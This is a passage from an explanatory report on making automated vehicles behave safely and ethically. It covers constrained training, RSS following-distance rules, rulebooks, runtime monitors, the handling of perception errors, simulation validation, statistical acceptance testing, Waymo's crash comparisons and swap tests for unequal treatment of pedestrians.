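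$$\max_\pi\ \min_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \big[J(\pi)-\lambda\,(D(\pi)-\eta)\big]$$

While the cost is over the limit, training raises λ, which increases the penalty for risk. Once the cost falls below the limit, λ shrinks and the policy can improve its driving again. Dangerous moments are rare in recorded traffic, so the researchers also replayed the most instructive ones more often.

They trained each agent on 1,300 scenarios from Waymo's public data and tested it on 75 others. The table gives average risk. Where a limit applied, the results are for the strictest one, 0.6.

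| Training | Risk to others | Risk to the car |
|---|---|---|
| No risk cost | 0.398 | 0.082 |
| Everyone's risk subtracted from the reward | 0.158 | 0.045 |
| Limit on the car's own risk | 0.099 | 0.041 |
| Limit on everyone's risk | 0.071 | 0.029 |

The limit worked better than an ordinary penalty. Protecting others also protected the car, though not at every limit. At 1.0, the agent that counted only its own risk was slightly safer for itself. In one scene, the agent trained without a risk cost tried to squeeze past a cyclist beside a queue of oncoming traffic, while the agent with a limit on everyone's risk stayed behind the cyclist.

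But the limit applies to the average cost. If 99 drives have a cost of 0.5 each and one has a cost of 10, the average is 0.595, and the policy passes. Results in the test also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.074 around the mean of 0.071. The agents received accurate positions for everyone nearby, and the risk calculation used the recorded future movements of pedestrians and cyclists with some noise added, neither of which is available to a car on the road. A training cost is a good way to get a policy that seldom needs correcting, but it cannot replace a check on what the policy proposes.

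### The following distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is such a check. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) developed it at Mobileye, a supplier of driving technology, and described it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. No car can avoid every crash, because a car boxed in on a motorway cannot escape another that steers into it. RSS therefore aims for a car that never causes a crash. It turns the legal duty of care into five rules: keep a safe distance from the car in front, do not cut in recklessly, do not insist on right of way, take care where the view is limited, and avoid any crash that the car can avoid without causing another.

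For two cars travelling in the same direction, the first rule requires a gap of at least

$$d=v_r\rho+\tfrac12a\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}$$

or zero if the result is negative. The rear car travels at $v_r$ and the front car at $v_f$. The rear car takes ρ seconds to respond, may accelerate by up to a in that time, and then brakes at $b_{\min}$ or harder. It assumes that the front car will never brake harder than $b_{\max}$.

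Suppose two cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2, $b_{\min}$ = 4 and $b_{\max}$ = 8 m/s². The rear car covers 10.25 metres before it starts to brake. It is then moving at 21 m/s and needs another 55.1 metres to stop. The front car stops in 25 metres. The gap must therefore be at least 10.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40.4 metres, which is about two seconds of driving.

When the gap falls below d, the rear car must, after its response time, brake at $b_{\min}$ or harder until the gap is safe again. A stationary rear car must not set off. The formula leaves exactly enough room for this response, so the rear car cannot hit the front car unless the front car brakes harder than $b_{\max}$ or reverses. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover, a program that checks every logical step, to confirm the proof for motion along the lane, and turned the verified model into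 code that can test simulated cars.

When several vehicles are nearby, the car calculates a separate acceleration limit for each and obeys the strictest. This works because RSS never requires a car to speed up for a vehicle behind it. Otherwise, a tailgater and a braking car in front could require the car to accelerate and brake at once.

The proof does not depend on how the car chose its action, so it covers a learned policy as well as a hand-written one. Its guarantee is stronger than that of any other guardrail described here, but it depends on the numbers in the formula being accurate. In the next table, one number changes at a time. The last column shows how many 4.5-metre cars could use a lane each hour if all of them kept the resulting gap.

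| Assumption | Gap | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 40.4 m | 1,600 |
| Front car brakes at 6 m/s² at most | 32.0 m | 1,970 |
| Front car brakes at 10 m/s² at most | 45.4 m | 1,440 |
| Front car could stop instantly | 65.4 m | 1,030 |
| Rear car takes 1 second to respond | 56.5 m | 1,180 |
| Rear car commits to braking at 6 m/s² | 22.0 m | 2,720 |

A maker that assumes nobody will brake harder than 6 m/s² gets a gap of 32 metres, and the lane carries 23 per cent more traffic. If the front car brakes at 8 m/s² and the rear car does only what the formula requires, the rear car hits it at about 29 km/h. The shorter gap saves everyone on the road a little time, but the people in the two cars bear the risk. Physics cannot determine whether that trade-off is acceptable, so the behaviour specification should list the assumed braking limit, $b_{\max}$, as an ethical choice.

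Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these parameters, because the values determine what each driver may assume about the others. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) gives the further reason that the line between assertive and aggressive driving depends on what a particular society accepts. Letting each maker choose its own values would also reward the one with the most optimistic assumptions about how other cars brake, since its cars would make the quickest progress.

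### Ranking rules that conflict

RSS avoids contradictions by keeping its duties few, but a car has many more rules to follow. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes how the self-driving company nuTonomy handled them. Each rule gives every possible outcome a violation score, where zero means full compliance, and the rulebook ranks the rules. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x breaks more badly than y, x breaks some higher-ranked rule less badly than y. If the collision rule ranks above the rule on road markings, the car crosses a double line to avoid an obstacle.

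The scores have to measure how far a car breaks a rule, because a car that must break one should break it as little as possible. For a limit of 45 km/h, the paper suggests counting the seconds above the limit, or multiplying those seconds by the largest excess. A car that speeds for two seconds and peaks at 60 km/h scores 2 on the first measure and 30 on the second. One that speeds for four seconds and peaks at 50 km/h scores 4 and 20. Lower scores are better, so the two measures rank these cars in opposite orders. Two makers with the same rule in the same place could therefore build cars that speed differently if they chose different measures.

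The ranking can also contain a questionable value judgment. In one of the paper's examples, the rule against crashes for which the car would be at fault ranks above the rule against crashes that others cause. The car therefore hits an obstacle in its own lane instead of swerving into an oncoming vehicle. Applied strictly, the same ranking treats a scrape the car causes as worse than a fatal crash someone else causes. This ranking suits a company worried about liability, and a regulator should ask why the company chose it.

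Rulebooks can also combine fixed and learned parts. Censi and colleagues suggest learning some values from data, such as the clearance that local drivers leave around obstacles, while keeping safety rules at the top. Bad data can then make the car drive awkwardly but cannot override a safety rule. A maker could fix the 1.5-metre minimum for cyclists this way and let the policy learn when to leave more. A new rule preserves the existing order only if it goes at the bottom, so anyone who inserts one higher up has to recheck conflicts involving the rules below it.

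Strict ranking is slow to compute because the planner has to solve for the top rules, fix that result, and then solve for the next rules down. In *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*, Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026) tried a faster version at Torc Robotics, a subsidiary of Daimler Truck. Their controller sorts nine families of rules into four tiers (safety, regulation, comfort and efficiency) and adds up the squared violations, with far larger weights on the higher tiers. It replans every 100 milliseconds. The median calculation took 28 milliseconds, but the slowest took 104, slightly over the limit.

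Weights favour the higher tiers but do not enforce the order. With made-up weights of 1,000 for safety and 1 for comfort, a safety violation of 0.01 adds a penalty of 1,000 × 0.01², or 0.1, while a comfort violation of 1 adds a penalty of 1. The controller would allow the small safety violation to make the ride smoother. Even the collision rule is a weighted penalty. The only fixed limits are on steering, acceleration and speed. Following distance is in the lowest tier, below comfort.

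In 150 simulated scenes from Waymo's data, the controller obeyed 16 safety and traffic rules about as often as the recorded human drivers, with an average difference of 0.04 percentage points. But it did worse at staying off surfaces unfit for driving (2.9 points lower) and obeying speed limits (2.3 points lower), mostly in the scenes where it strayed furthest from the human's path. The controller also used that path as a weak guide, which a car on the road would not have. The paper presents the controller as a research prototype with no formal safety guarantee.

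Hand-written rules can have loopholes too. The traffic-light rule, for example, grew stronger as the car approached the stop line. Without a correction, its strength would have turned negative at long range, and the controller would have earned a better score by accelerating towards the light. The researchers fixed this by setting the strength to zero beyond a certain distance.

Different scenes may call for different rankings of the rules. *ScenicRules* (2026) arranges rules in groups and swaps the priority of whole groups until the ranking agrees as well as possible with people's judgements of sample paths. This saves much work, but it means a few annotators can put progress above clearance. A maker that uses the method should fix the priority of the safety groups first.

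### Exceptions and their order

Social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural (SLEEC) rules handle conflict through exceptions, with each rule stating a default followed by "unless" clauses. In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026) describe software they built to enforce such rules while a machine is running. The software monitors conditions, determines which obligation applies, and overrides the machine's planned task if necessary.

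Researchers wrote nine rules for a robot that helps patients with diabetes to exercise and keep to a diet. In 750 randomly generated test cases, the software applying these rules chose the expected obligation every time. It took 76 milliseconds on average and 104 at most. A car at 20 m/s covers 1.5 metres in 76 milliseconds, so the delay would matter in an emergency but not in deciding whether to start an overtake. In further tests, the time to evaluate the rules grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses. For a ruleset about as large as Autocar, a published set of 39 rules, evaluation took 15 milliseconds.

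The perfect score shows only that the software follows the rules it has. The researchers fed it simulated conditions instead of real sensor readings. They also derived the expected answers from the same interpretation of the rules that the software uses, so the test cannot reveal a missing rule, which the paper lists as a threat to its results.

The order of the clauses can also cause mistakes. In this scheme, an exception applies only if the conditions of all the earlier exceptions also hold. One rule has the robot show the next exercise when the patient stops. Its exceptions cover, in order, a patient who did too few repetitions, one who has already had encouragement, and one with a physical problem, for whom the robot calls a nurse. A patient in pain who had completed every repetition would therefore see the next exercise. De Sanctis and colleagues chose this order so that the robot would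 respond in proportion, and they leave severe problems to its main program.

A carmaker could easily write the same trap by accident:

- If a slow cyclist is ahead, stay behind.
- Unless the cyclist is doing 10 mph or less and the road is clear, in which case overtake.
- Unless an ambulance is approaching from behind, in which case pull over.

If the cyclist is doing 12 mph, the first exception doesn't apply, so the software never checks the second and the car stays in front of the ambulance. The ambulance needs its own rule with a higher priority. Engineers can catch such gaps by testing every combination of conditions, including those the rule's author thought irrelevant, and three conditions produce only eight combinations.

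### A monitor that asks for another plan

A monitor can also leave the choice of action to the planner. *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to overtaking a cyclist, the scene that some of the same researchers discussed in their interviews with the 18 specialists. It gives the driver, the cyclist and the policymaker each a score between 0 and 1. The driver's score falls once the car has spent more than 10 seconds within 12 metres of the cyclist. The cyclist's score falls if the car comes within 8 metres, and falls further if it stays there for more than 5 seconds. The policymaker's score falls as the car crosses the centre line. When any score drops below 0.7, the monitor triggers a new plan, and the planner can temporarily reduce the penalty for entering the forbidden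 lane.

They simulated one overtake. Without the monitor, the car followed the cyclist, stopping and starting, and reached its goal in 35 seconds. With the monitor, the driver's score fell below 0.7 after 11.5 seconds, so the car crossed into the other lane, passed the cyclist and arrived after 18 seconds. The scores make the decision easy to explain afterwards, since a log would show that the car overtook because its occupant had waited too long.

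That is also the problem with these settings. By the paper's formula, a car 1.5 metres over the line still scores 0.74 with the policymaker, so the crossing counts as acceptable, but 12 seconds behind a cyclist does not. A specification with a strict rule on solid lines would forbid crossing the line to avoid that wait. Suryana and colleagues say that the monitor detects a conflict but does not resolve it, and that it cannot judge whether an overtake is safe with oncoming traffic. It supervised a conventional planner in this test, though in principle it could supervise a learned one.

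A maker could use the same design more cautiously. When a score is low, the car would search only among paths that pass the fixed rules, including the rule that requires a minimum clear view before pulling out.

### What the car does after a veto

Some vetoes are easy to handle. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) describes a planner that looks up the local traffic rules and removes overtaking from its list of manoeuvres in a no-passing zone, which still lets the car stay in its lane. But if a filter rejects every path the learned policy proposes, a car moving at 20 m/s is left without a plan.

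Hard braking is often unsafe. Suppose a guardrail mistakes a shadow for a pedestrian and brakes the car at 8 m/s². A van is 25 metres behind, and its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². The van hits the car at roughly 45 km/h. If the car had slowed at 4 m/s² instead, the van would have stopped in time. A guardrail should therefore adjust its braking to the distance of the hazard, the strength of the evidence for it and the traffic behind. Too much caution also causes problems in ordinary driving. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn that an overly defensive car confuses other drivers and blocks traffic. Automated cars already have a record of being hit from behind.

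The alternative is to hand over to a conventional planner. The Torc controller is useful for this role because it records how far it broke each rule in every cycle, so an investigator can see which rules it broke. But the researchers let it drive from the start of each scene. They did not test it taking over from a learned policy partway through a manoeuvre, such as when the car is over the line passing a cyclist and a van is approaching. Makers have to test the backup planner from the positions in which it would take control, including bad ones.

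Companies have published less about how they combine fixed rules with learned systems than a regulator would need. nuTonomy said in 2019 that its cars planned directly from a rulebook. Waymo says a separate layer validates every path its model generates, yet its cars have driven past stopped school buses. A validation layer is evidence of a sound design, but an assessor should also ask which rules it enforces, how often it intervenes and what the car does afterwards.

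The rate at which a guardrail intervenes can show whether the learned policy is getting worse. If a policy triggers the cyclist guardrail once in 10,000 passes and an update raises that to once in 500, passengers may notice nothing, because the guardrail corrects every case it detects. But the update has made the policy worse, and has probably also increased the number of cases the guardrail misses.

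### When the facts are wrong

Every rule in this section relies on sensors and on models that interpret their data. In the example with both cars at 20 m/s, suppose the front car is actually moving at 15 m/s but the rear car's software estimates 20. The correct gap is 51.3 metres, but the guardrail allows 40.4. The proof does not protect against this error because it uses the estimated speed.

A margin can absorb small errors. If the speed estimate may be wrong by 1 m/s, the car can assume that the car in front is travelling at 19 m/s rather than 20, which adds only 2.4 metres to the gap. A margin does not help when the sensors miss a cyclist, because the software does not apply a passing-distance rule to a person it has not detected. *TrafficSignBench* notes that filters have a related weakness, since violations become harder to detect and correct when conditions differ from the training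 data. The filter is then least reliable in the same conditions as the learned policy.

The guardrail should not rely solely on the same perception model as the policy. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose using at least two independent systems to detect each object. For example, if the cameras misread an obstacle, radar could still detect it and the car could stop. Engineers should also test the guardrail with deliberate errors, such as a pedestrian detected half a second late or a traffic light read as the wrong colour, and record how large an error it can tolerate.

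### Explicit models against learned ones

Gros, Kester and colleagues (2024) would go further than putting rules around a learned system. In *Addressing Ethical Challenges in Automated Vehicles*, they argue that deep learning is the wrong foundation for a car that has to act on society's values. A deep network has no explicit model of the world or explicit statement of what matters, so people cannot inspect its values or update them directly. It may put efficiency ahead of safety without anyone realising, and after a crash nobody can explain its decision in court. It is also hard to undo what the network has learned from bad examples.

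They propose separating the car's skill from its goals. Developers would be responsible for how well the car perceives and plans. The public would help define an ethical goal function, like the one Reed and colleagues propose, and regulators would check it against the law. This version would score actions by moral as well as physical harm, and would consider how the people affected experience that harm.

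Later evidence has weakened part of the case against deep learning. Gros and colleagues doubt that such systems can cope with situations outside their training data, but Waymo's cars, which rely heavily on trained models, have since driven more than 200 million driverless miles. The paper's main example is also weak, because the paper presents GAIA-1, from the British company Wayve, as a driving system, while Wayve describes it as a model that generates video of driving scenes. Engineers can also retrain a network without the bad examples, though retraining adds cost.

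The case for rules alone is even weaker, for reasons given in the same paper. Experts have to write the rules by hand, which is slow, expensive and prone to error. The rules then have to be maintained, and the number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable. Explicit models are also poor at recognising what is in a camera image. Elluswamy's puddle example shows a similar limit in planning. Gros and colleagues therefore recommend a hybrid, in which learned models handle perception and prediction while an explicit layer oversees them.

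That leaves less of a dispute than the paper's opening suggests. Its objection about control still holds despite the progress in learned driving, because a policy can drive very well and still give cyclists less room than the public wants. If a regulator raises the required gap from 1.5 metres to 1.8, a maker with a guardrail can change one number and begin testing the same day, while a maker without one has to collect new examples, retrain the model and hope that the rest of its behaviour hasn't changed.

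## Testing the finished system before release

A policy that passed every check during training can still fail once engineers connect it to its guardrails, sensors and brakes. For example, a guardrail may interrupt a safe overtaking maneuver halfway through. The maker therefore has to test the whole car with the exact software version it intends to release.

The acceptance test has four stages. Testers draw scenarios from the behaviour specification, run them in simulation, repeat a sample on a closed track, and then drive on public roads with a trained person ready to take over. This order limits the danger to other people, because a simulated crash injures nobody and a track uses dummies, while a road test involves passers-by who never agreed to take part. UNECE's *ADS* (2026), the UN proposal for a global technical regulation, requires virtual, track and real-world testing. In October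 2026 the European Commission gave a UN working group a list of testing provisions that still need work, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules.

### Choosing the scenarios

The example specification requires a gap of at least 1.5 metres when passing a cyclist and a clear view of at least 200 metres before pulling out. Testers first list what could make the car break these requirements, such as the cyclist's speed and steadiness, lane width, light, weather and oncoming traffic. Four values for each of these six factors give 4,096 combinations. A couple of dozen well-chosen scenarios can cover every pair of values, because each scenario contains 15 pairs. These scenarios may miss a fault that occurs only under three conditions at once, such as dusk, rain and an unsteady cyclist, so testers should add the combinations they have most reason to worry about.

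Many faults appear close to a threshold. The car is allowed to cross a solid line to pass a cyclist travelling at 10 mph or less, so the test set should include cyclists at 9.5 and 10.5 mph. Some scenarios must also require the car to overtake, because a car that never overtakes would get a perfect score for passing distance.

Testers need a random sample of the situations the car will meet in its operational design domain, to measure how often it breaks a rule, and a separate set of hard cases, to see how it fails. If they pool the two, the failure rate describes neither ordinary nor difficult driving.

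Testing whether an automated car obeys a whole traffic code requires checking far more than one manoeuvre. One study summarised by GlobalAutoRegs developed 398 criteria for this and proposed applying them in simulation, on closed courses and on real roads.

### What makes a simulation credible

A driving simulator has to reproduce how the car moves, what its sensors register and how other people react. Each of these can be wrong independently. The tyres may grip too well, the camera images may be too clean, or a simulated cyclist may ride in a straighter line than any real cyclist could.

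A simulator that is accurate enough for one purpose may be too inaccurate for another. If engineers have checked it only for passing distances on dry roads, they don't know whether it is accurate for braking on ice. The Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026) therefore asks applicants to show that their virtual testing is suitable for its application.

Testers set a limit on the simulator's error by running the same scenarios in simulation and on a track and comparing the results. Suppose that over 40 passes the simulator shows an average of 4 centimetres more room than the track measurements, and the differences have a standard deviation of 6 centimetres. If the differences follow a bell curve, the standard multiplier for a limit that covers 99 per cent of passes with 95 per cent confidence is 2.94. The limit is then 4 + 2.94 × 6, or about 22 centimetres, so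 a simulated pass counts as leaving 1.5 metres only if it leaves at least 1.72. A car that usually leaves 1.65 metres in simulation would fail, even though most of its real passes might be legal.

The maker can then build a better simulator or teach the car to leave more room. The maker can also run more pairs, though this helps only a little because the multiplier falls slowly. If testers don't assume a bell curve, they need about 300 pairs and have to use the largest difference they find.

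The limit holds only for conditions like those on the track. If all 40 runs took place in daylight, it doesn't cover dusk. It also covers only the distance, so testers should check whether the simulated and real cars made the same decision. If the simulated car waits behind the cyclist but the real car pulls out, adding a margin in centimetres won't correct the simulator's error.

Repeated runs of the same scenario can also give different results. GlobalAutoRegs reports that in October 2026 Japan listed difficulties with reproducibility among its concerns about end-to-end systems. Testers should run some scenarios several times without changing anything. If the car leaves 1.8 metres of clearance on one run and 1.4 on the next, a single good result is weak evidence of how it will handle that scene.

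### How many passes are enough

Suppose the car makes 3,000 simulated passes, each in a scenario drawn independently, and never goes below the required distance. Its true rate of violations could still be above zero. If the rate is p, the chance of n passes without a violation is $(1-p)^n$. Testers look for the rate at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

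If a system passes 3,000 tests without a failure, testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that its true failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. If the rate were higher, a clean run this long would happen less than 5 per cent of the time. Statisticians call this method of estimating the limit the rule of three.

If the car commits five violations in 3,000 passes, the observed rate is 1.7 in 1,000, but the upper bound is 3.5 in 1,000. Testers find the upper bound by calculating the rate at which five or fewer violations would occur only 5 per cent of the time. At that rate, the car would average 10.5 violations in 3,000 passes.

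Requiring a perfect score can reject good cars. A car with a true violation rate of 1 in 10,000, ten times better than the limit, would still fail a 3,000-pass test about one time in four. A longer test that allows a few violations gives the same assurance about bad cars and rejects fewer good ones.

| Violations allowed | Passes needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 | Chance that a car with a true rate of 1 in 10,000 succeeds |
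|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 74% |
| 1 | 4,750 | 92% |
| 2 | 6,300 | 97% |
| 5 | 10,520 | Over 99% |

Engineers should still investigate every violation, including those the test allows, because one pass at 40 centimetres is more serious than two passes just under the 1.5-metre limit.

One in 1,000 is also a weak standard for a large fleet. The 1,000 cars in the first section's example pass cyclists 14.6 million times a year, so at that rate they would commit 14,600 violations. Showing that the rate is below 1 in a million would take three million passes without a violation, which is practical only in simulation. Smaller categories need their own totals, because if 150 of the 3,000 passes took place at night, a clean record shows only that the violation rate at night is below about 2 per cent.

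### From the track to the road

The track stage uses real brakes and sensors, and dummies that move like people. Testers should choose some scenarios at random and add those in which the simulated car came closest to failing. If a track result falls outside the error limit, they should stop relying on the simulator for that kind of scenario until they know why.

Testers use the road stage mainly to find situations that nobody thought to simulate. The Vehicle Certification Agency's *Piloting of Self-Driving Vehicles* explains that in Britain, driving is a trial if someone is ready to resume control and a pilot if there is no safety driver. During a trial, testers can compare real traffic with simulated traffic. If real cyclists swerve round potholes twice as often as simulated cyclists do, the simulated sample was too easy and testers need to run it again.

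Road tests collect data on passing distances quickly. Twenty cars that each pass 40 cyclists a day reach 3,000 passes in less than four days, though many of those passes will be on the same streets. Takeovers need more care because a safety driver who brakes early to prevent a possible collision also stops testers from seeing what the car would have done. Testers should recreate each takeover in simulation and let the car continue. They should not set a pass mark for the raw number of takeovers, because a maker could lower that number by telling its drivers to wait longer.

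### Why mileage cannot come first

Testing the cars by letting them drive and counting the deaths would take years, and if they turned out to be more dangerous than human drivers, people would die in the process. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, published in November 2026, puts the American death rate for the first half of the year at 1.02 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive about 294 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its rate is lower. A test fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 mph day and night would take more than 13 years to drive that far. To show that it is ten times safer, as Families for Safe Streets wants, the fleet would need to drive 2.9 billion miles without a death.

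Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American metropolitan areas by the end of June 2026. Even if nobody had died, that would be slightly too few miles for a statistically significant comparison of deaths, and the company says it cannot yet make one. It can compare injuries because they are far more common.

| Crashes | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
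|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Any injury | 1,023 | 182 | 82% |
| Injury, with a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injury, with a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Injury, one vehicle into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |

(The totals in the first two rows follow from the published rates and reductions.)

Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports it must file with NHTSA. For human drivers, it uses police reports and traffic volumes from the same areas, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. People fail to report about 32 per cent of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for them. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74 per cent.

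The small number of crashes leaves some uncertainty about these reductions. If the human figure is treated as exact, three serious crashes are compatible with a reduction of about 85 to 99 per cent, and nine cyclist crashes with a reduction of 74 to 94 per cent. Even the lower ends of these ranges are large improvements. Some of the cars were empty, which left fewer people to injure, but crashes in which an airbag deployed also fell by 82 per cent, and Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside.

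The comparison has several limits. Waymo ran it, although other researchers can check it against public data and the methods come from peer-reviewed papers. It covers surface streets in cities without much snow. It combines many versions of the software, so it doesn't describe the version awaiting release. The human group includes drunk and distracted drivers, while the British and UN standard is a competent and careful driver. If careful drivers had half the average crash rate (an invented figure), an 82 per cent reduction would shrink to 64 per cent. An insurance study partly addresses the last problem by comparing Waymo with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90 per cent fewer bodily injury claims.

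This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than average human drivers on the same kinds of street, but not that they make fair or lawful choices. The crash figures don't count a car that passes 80 centimetres from a cyclist without touching anyone, or one that passes a stopped school bus while no child is crossing. The figures also can't show who bears the remaining risk. If a tenth of pedestrians belonged to some group and the car were three times as dangerous to them as to anyone else, they would be the victims in about 1.8 of the seven pedestrian crashes on average, instead of 0.7. That difference is too small to distinguish from chance.

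Researchers can learn about rare crashes sooner by reconstructing fatal ones in simulation and putting the automated car in place of one of the drivers. Waymo did this for crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its system avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82 per cent of them when it replaced the other driver. But people caused those crashes, and an automated car may cause different ones.

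Researchers can also count near misses and other warning signs. The European Commission tested two of these on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. This measure is useful when a car is following another vehicle, but testers would still need a separate one for cyclists.

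### Testing the choices themselves

In *On Testing Ethical Autonomous Decision-Making*, Akintunde, Brandão and colleagues at King's College London propose a framework for testing a car's choices directly. The framework first generates scenarios in which duties conflict, aiming for as much variety as possible. The car drives through them, and a program called a conformance analyser compares its actions with an ethical model. People with a stake in the outcome then review a sample of passes and failures and mark the verdicts they reject. A learning program adjusts the ethical model to fit their objections, and the cycle repeats until they have no objections. They then agree with the test's verdicts, but the car may still fail in many of the scenarios.

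The ethical model can take three forms. A duty-based model gives each action a value V. After the car has sensed the events α and taken action a, the analyser compares a with the best available action a*:

$$V(a^*\mid\alpha)-V(a\mid\alpha)\le\varepsilon$$

The car passes if the difference is no more than the tolerance ε. In the paper's example, blocking an ambulance has a value of −1, damaging another car −0.5 and hitting a person −2. Suppose the car blocks the ambulance because giving way would damage a neighbouring car. Giving way was the best action, with a value of −0.5, so the car falls short by 0.5 and fails if the tolerance is 0.1. If the car could only make room by hitting a pedestrian, blocking the ambulance would be the best action, and the car would pass by doing so.

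This version looks only at the last action. A car that speeds into a narrow street and has only bad options left would pass if it picked the least bad one. The version based on consequences avoids this because it scores the whole sequence of actions and their effects on everyone. The third version compares the car with a "robotic saint", a collection of situations paired with exemplary responses. Akintunde and colleagues suggest learning this collection from driving logs, with accidents as bad examples. Most rolling stops don't end in accidents, so a collection learned this way would probably include rolling through stop signs as an exemplary response.

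The framework is an initial proposal, and its most useful part for a maker is the review by stakeholders. Suppose a car passes a cyclist at 1.5 metres on loose gravel and the analyser accepts this because the specification requires no more. A cyclist on the panel objects that gravel makes a bicycle swerve. The panel has found a gap in the specification, which the maker should fill before the acceptance test. If the ethical model can still change after the test, a maker can turn a failure into a pass by finding people who disagree with the verdict.

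Akintunde and colleagues also want to generate dilemmas, in which the available actions have similar ethical status. *Doubting Driverless Dilemmas* argues that such cases are too contrived to be useful and should not inform engineering or policy. Another reason to leave them out of an acceptance test is that, under the framework's own formula, two actions with nearly the same value differ by an amount within the tolerance, so the car passes whichever it chooses. Dilemmas therefore reveal little about the car, though they can help people check whether the values are right.

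In *From Driverless Dilemmas to More Practical Common-Sense Tests for Automated Vehicles*, De Freitas, Censi and colleagues propose testing whether automated cars show common sense in ordinary traffic. Society presumes, rightly or wrongly, that someone who passes a driving test will also behave sensibly in situations the test did not include. De Freitas and colleagues argue that we probably should not presume the same of automated cars. They want cars to be safe, predictable, reasonable, uniform, comfortable and explainable, according to Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *Driverless dilemmas instilling human common sense aboard autonomous vehicles*.

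A tester can turn most of these words into measurements. For the cyclist, "predictable" might mean that the car signals at least three seconds before pulling out and doesn't abandon a pass without cause. "Uniform" might mean that two cars with the same software do the same thing in the same scene. "Comfortable" could be a limit on braking, except in emergencies, so that safety always comes first. "Reasonable" is harder to reduce to numbers because it depends on the whole scene, so testers need human judges to assess it.

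### Borrowing from driving examiners

Driving examiners already make such judgements. According to the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency's *Guide to assessment and marking*, British examiners watch the candidate drive and compare what they see with a list of competencies. They train to a uniform standard, and the agency checks the quality of their marking.

The DVSA and the Vehicle Certification Agency (VCA) have adapted this method for automated cars. The Department for Transport says they have produced a set of behavioural competencies for assessing commercial pilot schemes. It expects the competencies to apply later to full authorisation. The Dutch vehicle authority, the RDW, is considering a similar assessment for automated lane-keeping systems. The assessment would compare the car's driving with categories taken from several human driving standards.

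An examiner can notice problems that a list of limits misses, such as a car that keeps every required distance but hesitates so long at a junction that other drivers start guessing what it will do. The method's weakness is its small sample. If the car passes five cyclists correctly during a 40-minute drive, the exact formula shows only that its violation rate is below 45 per cent. A learner gets a licence on similar evidence because of the presumption that De Freitas and colleagues would not extend to cars.

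Examiners are therefore more useful marking a random sample of recordings from all stages of the test, including the simulated drives. Two examiners should mark each recording separately so that testers can measure how far the two agree beyond chance. Where recordings of people and the car driving look the same, some can come from human drivers, without the examiners knowing which. Akintunde and colleagues describe an older version of this idea, the "Moral Turing Test", in which an observer compares a machine's behaviour with that of people without knowing which is which. Blind marking stops examiners from being stricter or more lenient with a machine. It also shows how the car compares with good human drivers, provided the maker doesn't choose them.

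### Changing only the person

A swap test checks whether the car treats people differently because of who they are. Testers build a scene with a pedestrian at the kerb, run it, change only the person's age, sex or skin colour, and run it again. The car should make the same manoeuvre both times.

It is difficult to change only one characteristic of a pedestrian between tests. A child is shorter than an adult and may be harder to detect for that reason alone. To test whether age affects the car's response, testers can compare a 30-year-old and a 75-year-old of the same height, in the same clothes and walking at the same speed. Children need a separate test because the specification may let the car slow down more for them.

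Suppose testers run 1,000 pairs in which only skin colour changes, and record whether the car gives way.

| | Gives way to the darker-skinned person | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Gives way to the lighter-skinned person** | 940 | 30 |
| **Does not** | 10 | 20 |

The car fails the test because it gives way to 97 per cent of the lighter-skinned pedestrians and 95 per cent of the darker-skinned ones, a small difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. It treats both people alike in 960 pairs, so all the evidence about unequal treatment comes from the other 40. In 30 of those it gives way only to the lighter-skinned person, and in 10 only to the darker-skinned person. If skin colour made no difference, the 40 pairs should divide about evenly, and a division at least this uneven would happen by chance only about once in 450 tests.

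Testers should compare passing distances in a similar way. They should first repeat scenes without changing the people in them, to measure how much the distance varies by itself. Suppose it usually varies by 10 centimetres. A difference of 3 centimetres in a single pair of scenes would then mean nothing, but an average difference of 3 centimetres over 1,000 pairs would almost never happen by chance. The specification should state the largest average difference it permits, so that the limit is set before anyone sees which group got less room.

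The manoeuvre also depends on where the car predicts the person will go. In their review of vehicle testing, Fernández Llorca et al. (2025), a group of European and American experts, treat this prediction as part of perception. A car might detect two people equally well but predict that only one will wait at the kerb. Testers should therefore record the predicted path as well as the final action.

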